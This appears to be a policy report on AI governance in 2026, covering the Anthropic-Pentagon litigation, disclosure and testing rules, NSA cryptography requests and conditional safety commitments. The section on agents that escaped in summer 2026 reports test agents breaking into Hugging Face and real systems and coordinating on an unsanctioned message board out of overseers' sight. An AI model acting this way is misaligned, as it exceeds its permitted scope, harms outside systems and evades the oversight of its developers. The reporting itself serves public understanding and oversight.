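1. Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude after delivering it, so it has no "kill switch".
2. The Pentagon will need newer versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
3. Anthropic trains each version and builds restrictions into it.
4. Anthropic refuses to permit some lawful uses that the Pentagon considers essential.
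5. A later version might therefore decline a task that the armed forces need done.

Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, such as blocking it from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped government users' requests more than once. But the only such episode Lin described, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, so it is weaker evidence about military models.

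Anthropic's refusal also doesn't make it certain that a future model would disobey. If the Pentagon's tests showed that a new version refused too much, it could keep the old one and lose only the improvement. The majority's remark about amber is a fair reply, since a model can fall well behind its rivals within months. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by changing suppliers, without declaring anyone a risk.

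Exclusion has one practical advantage over changing suppliers, which is that it works even when the government doesn't know which contractors' products contain the developer's model. Many of the Pentagon's contractors had built Claude into their own products, and the Pentagon might not have known where. The majority accepted that Hegseth could cut off Claude entirely without "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor. That reasoning would justify telling contractors not to use Claude in work for the Pentagon. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with the risk from subcontractors, and that the Pentagon had not explained why those rules were inadequate.

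The concern about updates applies to every frontier developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit any large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

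Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in having refused the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term. Henderson described the choice facing whichever company replaced it: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier that accepts the term reduces that risk but does not remove it, because its next model may still refuse some requests.

### Refusing a contract and criticising the government

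The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but not that the advocacy had caused the penalty. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon awarded it a contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he rejected its contract term.

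Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. Anthropic had been resisting the term in private for months without any mention of a supply chain risk. Hegseth raised this only after the press covered the dispute, and carried out the threat the day after Amodei publicly criticised the Pentagon's position.

The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and the public criticism. The wording of the government's documents is more useful, but it supports both explanations. Michael's memo lists both Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its conduct in the press as sources of risk. Katsas thought that insults like Hegseth's were seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official act is lawful, and noted that Hegseth also demanded access to Claude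 for every lawful purpose in the same post.

The breadth of the government's response supports Lin's view. Refusing a contract term gives the Pentagon a reason to stop buying Claude, but it gives the housing finance regulator none. The majority had to judge only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute explains much better. It is quite possible that the Pentagon would have excluded Claude over the contract alone, and that anger at Anthropic's publicity explains the boycott and the government-wide ban.

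### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Acts under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Cause of the penalty | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
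| Notice | Required beforehand, since nothing was urgent | Permissible afterwards, because of urgency |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon had considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under section 4713, so Lin could not rule on that exclusion. The D.C. Circuit did not review the section 3252 designation, and Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. A company that is not an adversary subverting military systems can still be a person who manipulates a product, at least as Katsas defines "manipulate."

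The rulings are harder to reconcile on other points. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about essentially the same decision. They also disagreed about urgency. The majority held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later, and that any error was harmless because Anthropic received the supporting material on 19 March and failed to change Hegseth's mind by 3 June. Lin saw no emergency, since the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new model. The Pentagon gave itself months to remove Claude, which supports her view, although it might still have been urgent to stop contractors from building Claude into new systems.

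These conflicts do not cancel either ruling, because appeals from Lin's court go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In practice, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon, directly or through contractors. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and military contractors may use it in work for customers other than the Pentagon.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges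 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the warning that the Pentagon could punish other American companies for refusing its demands.

Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic’s. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split with Lin and the strong dissent also make a rehearing more likely than usual. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

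The government has separately appealed to the Ninth Circuit against the temporary injunction Lin issued in March. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. If the full D.C. Circuit turns Anthropic down, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain in the meantime.

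## What developers must tell governments about dangerous capabilities

Governments depend on frontier developers for information as well as for models. A developer is usually the first to learn that a new model can break into a bank's computer systems or weaken a cipher, and officials cannot prepare for a capability they don't know about. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned what a customer may do with a model, but duties to disclose can also apply to companies that sell nothing to a government.

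### Four duties and their legal force

A developer may have to publish its safety policies, report incidents, give officials access to its models for testing, and protect its models and findings from theft. Each duty is more or less binding depending mostly on where the company does business.

| Duty | California and New York | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety policies | Law | Mainly documents for the regulator, with some published summaries | Voluntary |
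| Report incidents | Law | Law | Voluntary |
| Give access for testing | No duty | Law, if the European Commission demands it | Voluntary |
| Protect models from theft | Publish a security policy and follow it | Law | No general rule, though contracts and export controls may require it |

A company must publish its policies, which the public can compare with what the company does, and must report incidents to a particular agency, which may keep the reports confidential.

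The rules on theft mostly concern a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it, but a dangerous finding may be only a few pages of mathematics. No general American law requires a company to keep an unclassified discovery secret. The government can classify work that it pays for or controls, and export rules cover some technical know-how, but a company that finds a weakness with its own model and money is largely free to decide whom to tell.

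### What the state laws and the EU rules require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar as amended and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

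The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act binds all of them, whether or not they signed the code.

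| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

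The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. California's penalty would be negligible for a company that size, so the state relies much more on embarrassment and on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report a serious danger.

California also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The law focuses on catastrophes, which are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if someone dies or is hurt. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would not qualify, although regulators could learn the most from them before anyone is harmed.

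### Testing before release in the United States

No federal statute requires a developer to let the government test a model. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) remained. CAISI's tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

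The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for government access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. Neither the institute nor its American counterpart can fine a company for handing over a model late or not at all. Both depend on goodwill and on companies wanting experts with access to secret intelligence to look for dangers that company staff might miss.

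The White House became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) recounts. The resulting order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

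1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

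The order says that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". But Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the arrangement voluntary in form with "significant institutional architecture" behind it, and events in June suggest that it was less voluntary in practice. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive in mid-June that forced it to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that this was a "soft compliance" system in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides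 that its model threatens national security.

In December 2026, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain what legal power the government had used. A developer may comply without being ordered to, because it wants government contracts and has seen how the administration treated Anthropic. This pressure can quickly stop a dangerous release, but it can also stop a harmless one, and because the company has formally volunteered, it has no government decision to appeal.

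*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would write testing into law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long given the pace of AI progress. In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters,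 *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

As of early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the companies disagree about them. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block risky models, OpenAI wants one federal standard in place of the state laws, and Google prefers an industry-backed body to verify voluntary audits. Anthropic's position is consistent with its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because a company can accept the government's power to block its model and still object to some of the uses officials have in mind.

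### The European exemption for military and national security uses

The AI Act's exemption for systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes covers private contractors as well as armies. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is the better framework for weapons and military operations.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to target-recognition software that a company builds only for the French army, but if the company also sells the software to a port for spotting smugglers, that version must comply. The Act also covers police work, which counts as law enforcement rather than national security, although a counter-terrorism unit may use the same system for both.

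General-purpose models are a harder case, because the exclusion mentions AI systems but not the models inside them. A developer that offers a model to the European public must still assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, even if an army is also a customer. But the Commission has no power over the army's system. If an error in the model led an officer to approve the wrong target, the Act would probably not require anyone to tell the Commission.

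The exemption therefore leaves target selection, intelligence analysis and military surveillance without an AI regulator at European level. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, concludes that a European developer refusing a military use has only its contract to rely on. That is a fair description of the developer's position, but the army is still subject to the laws of war, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. These rules govern what a state may do to people, but do not require it to test a model before using it or to tell its supplier when the model fails.

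California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not assess for the state what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator with Anthropic, seems content with that. According to Constantin, he suggested in September that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms.

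### The agents that escaped in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI admitted in a report in late August that it could have reacted sooner.

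Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

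SB 53 probably did not require any of these disclosures. The clause on loss of control does not apply because nobody is known to have been hurt. The clause on deception fits the Hugging Face case better, since the agents used a channel that OpenAI had not approved and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. A regulator would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would find this awkward to deny because it called the break-in a "warning shot".

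California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This argument does not depend on whether the break-in meets SB 53's definition of an incident. It also requires developers to do more than report properly, since a developer could file a perfect report within 15 days and still have run the test carelessly.

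By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover this conduct, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase was meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, and whether it includes a laboratory test that got out by accident is a new question. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not apply at the stage when developers know least about what a model will do.

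The White House finished the voluntary framework required by the June order by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August it went through the document with representatives of more than ten companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the result as secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". 高 adds that the framework covers only closed models, so for the time being a developer that releases downloadable weights can skip the tests. This gap is strange because nobody can recall a downloaded model if a danger is discovered later.

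On 29 September, six companies signed the public White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord contains four commitments, mainly on internal controls and independent audits. In practice, the phrase "morally binding" in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* means that nobody can sue over a breach.

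Deadlines followed in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have independent board members review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also choose and hire the auditors, so an auditor who finds too many problems may worry about losing the client.

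Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies had asked the Senate for more than the accord provides. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition complained that companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". It wanted binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The accord provides for audits but does not make them mandatory.

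### The request to pause cryptography research

The argument over secrecy grew sharper when the danger came from knowledge itself. On 3 December The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied the report at the time, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

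In VandeHei's fuller account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked for a pause, partly because it feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company agreed.

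On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

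These accounts could be consistent, because an agency can ask two companies to stop one line of research and sincerely deny that it is slowing AI. Given VandeHei's report, officials probably made some such request, but nobody has described a legal order. A request from the NSA still has unusual weight, because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, has made the best-known case against a pause. In her article, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should coordinate with security agencies before disclosing anything that threatens systems in use. She objects to slowing the research itself, for two reasons:

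1. People can trust a cipher only because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research leaves everyone less sure which ciphers are safe.
2. Nobody can keep a mathematical discovery within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making it.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her first reason is standard doctrine in the field and does not depend on her word. Her second reason is less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses with unreleased models that few others can match, so a rival might need many months to catch up, and defenders could use that time. But two companies made such discoveries separately and in quick succession, which suggests that a third could.

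The risk of theft is a better argument for a pause than the hope of staying ahead. A spy can copy each further result and use it without the model or computing power that produced it. But this risk is at least as good a reason to tighten security as to pause. It is also a weaker reason to pause if other researchers are likely to reach the result anyway, because a pause would then mainly keep defenders from learning about it.

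### What to publish and what to withhold

Anthropic had treated earlier discoveries differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, so publication gave criminals almost nothing, while the designers of new standards could act on it at once. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time, because the world is still choosing its next generation of ciphers.

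Publication also lets outsiders check the result. Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours. A partial result like the one on AES is harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors say. For the December findings, the public has to take the word of the companies and the government.

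The December weaknesses affect systems in use, so publishing the methods could help any state with enough computing power. Banks and hospitals can protect themselves without the methods, but they need to know which ciphers to replace and how soon. The date of the warning matters because spies can record messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that some data is already in danger when *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to replace the old cipher, and *z* is the number of years until attackers can break it.

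Suppose a hospital must protect its records for ten years and needs three years to change its systems, and an attack becomes practical in twelve years. Records it sends in the last year before the change will become readable before their ten years are up. If the warning comes six months late, another six months of records will be exposed. VandeHei dates the companies' private conversations with the government to the summer, and the NSA called publicly for a faster transition on 2 December. The companies have withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge whether that delay was reasonable.

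Partial disclosure also caused problems. In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum schemes, the NSA called for urgent upgrades, and officials announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

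Secrecy about the escaped agents is much harder to justify. Hugging Face needed to know quickly to fix the flaw, and other developers needed to check their own test environments. Once the victim has fixed the flaw, a description of how a test went wrong is of little use to an attacker. The main remaining reason to withhold it is to spare the developer embarrassment or a lawsuit, and that is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

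The White House has a reason to keep the questions in its AI testing framework secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well on them or to hide an ability, and foreign states would learn what worries the NSA. That does not explain why the procedure must be secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by then a coalition of left and right was asking for its release, and that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. The government could keep the questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a review takes and on what grounds it may hold a model back.

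The NSA is also an unusual body to entrust with a cryptographic weakness, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and warned Microsoft only in 2017, after hackers had stolen its tool for doing so. That spring, criminals used the leaked tool in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. An interagency process decides whether to disclose or exploit such flaws, but its individual decisions are secret. In December 2026, however, the agency pressed everyone to abandon the weak ciphers, which will eventually end its access to whatever they protect, although it could still read messages it had already recorded.

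The developers are one of the few checks on how the NSA uses the weaknesses they report, because they could warn the public if the agency kept a weakness secret. They would be less able to do so if only a small team working with the agency knew the details, and less willing while the agency reviews their unreleased models. Researchers who find software flaws have dealt with a similar problem by setting a publication date in advance. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Replacing a cipher takes years, so a developer would have to allow much longer and might never publish the method, but it could still commit to a date for naming the affected ciphers and saying when it found the weakness.

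## Safety commitments when competitors do not share them

A developer that spends three extra months making a model safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The leading companies promise protections in their safety frameworks, and each has had to decide what happens to those protections if a competitor doesn't adopt them.

### "If" and "unless"

A company can make a safety commitment unilateral, so that it applies regardless of what competitors do, or conditional on their behavior. In a conditional commitment, the company might promise to take a precaution *if* its competitors take it too, or *unless* a competitor fails to take it.

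A promise to hold back a dangerous model is usually stricter when worded with "unless" rather than "if", because developers know little about one another's unreleased models. Suppose two developers have each made such a promise, and neither knows how careful the other is. If each promised to hold back "if" the other is careful, neither has to, because neither has evidence of the other's care. A promise to hold back "unless" the other is careless would bind each developer until it had evidence of carelessness.

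### What the companies now promise

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

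The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Outside these cases, the policy required Anthropic to stop.

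Anthropic dropped the rule on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

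Anthropic's recommendations for all developers can be much stricter than its plans for itself. For example, it thinks that once models could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, every developer should protect its models roughly to level 4 on a security scale from the think tank RAND, a level meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states. For its own models at that threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, applied to more kinds of request.

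Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this situation has not arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. An appendix sets out what it will do in light of its competitors' conduct:

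| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
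| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | Nothing specific, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the most dangerous kind of race, and the one where the 2023 promise would have mattered most. The first two rows also apply only when a model is "highly capable", meaning that it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will have to judge for itself whether a row applies, and it expects to often lack the information to know. Because its promise to match careful competitors is conditional, this uncertainty leaves it free to continue.

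Version 3 also added some duties that don't depend on competitors. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic also sets and publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". By its own assessment, it met one of these early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, a goal due in January 2027, and had compared the system with the outsiders it pays to do the same.

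In April 2025 OpenAI added an "unless" clause to its Preparedness Framework for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements", but only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and only if it kept its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

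Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause is still a firmer promise than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI's requirements apply until it announces otherwise. Its weak point is the check on overall risk, which becomes easier to pass as the situation gets worse, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once a rival has released one like it.

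Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is harder to classify. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, was still the latest version the company listed in July. In it, Google DeepMind commits to preparing "proactive mitigation plans" for when its models reach dangerous levels of capability. According to ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model widely, and the company acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version, writing that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment on the Frontier Risk blog, welcomes the new version's stricter security standard but objects that the framework still relies on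 the company's internal judgment.

The OpenAI Charter, from 2018, contains the most generous promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and would work out the details case by case. Its board could therefore avoid the promise without repealing it, by finding fault with the rival's values. It is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound.

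### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how competition can push developers to neglect safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
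- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, for enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

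1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*.
2. If it goes just below that, it wins and can expect a payoff of about *s* − *d*.
3. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Cutting safety is therefore worthwhile for the follower when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

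The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. In short, *s* = min(1, *d*/*e*), which is also the paper's result for teams with full information. With a lead of 0.2, enmity makes an enormous difference:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

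To check the middle row, suppose the leader chose *s* = 0.6. The follower could win at just under 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get by holding back, so the leader would lose. If the leader chose *s* = 0.4 instead, the follower would get 0.2 either way and have no reason to cut further.

The paper also finds that extra teams tend to increase the danger, because they narrow the gap between the top two. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that might choose a moderate level of safety when it doesn't know where it stands has to cut almost all its safety precautions if it knows it is barely ahead.

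The original model has no binding promises, but one is easy to add. If *d* = 0.2, *e* = 0.5 and the leader publicly binds itself to full safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of a good outcome rises from 40% to almost 80%. The leader loses the race but makes the world safer, which is the opposite of what Anthropic fears.

If a third team is 0.05 behind the second, the two followers race each other once the leader has bound itself. The same formula gives a safety level of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the chance of a good outcome falls to 10%. Both followers would have done better to let the leader win, which was worth 0.5 to each, but neither can trust the other to hold back. Whether a unilateral promise helps therefore depends on how many careless competitors are close together behind the company that makes it. Amodei describes the leading American companies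 as rarely more than a few months apart, which resembles the three-team case. This somewhat supports Anthropic's reasoning, though nobody knows the real values of *d* and *e*.

The model assumes a single winner and a single disaster, while real companies release many AI systems and can learn from small accidents. It also assumes that teams can't make agreements and that no government can stop them. Safety only slows a team down in the model, which leaves out the staff and customers a company might gain by being careful.

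### The race to the top

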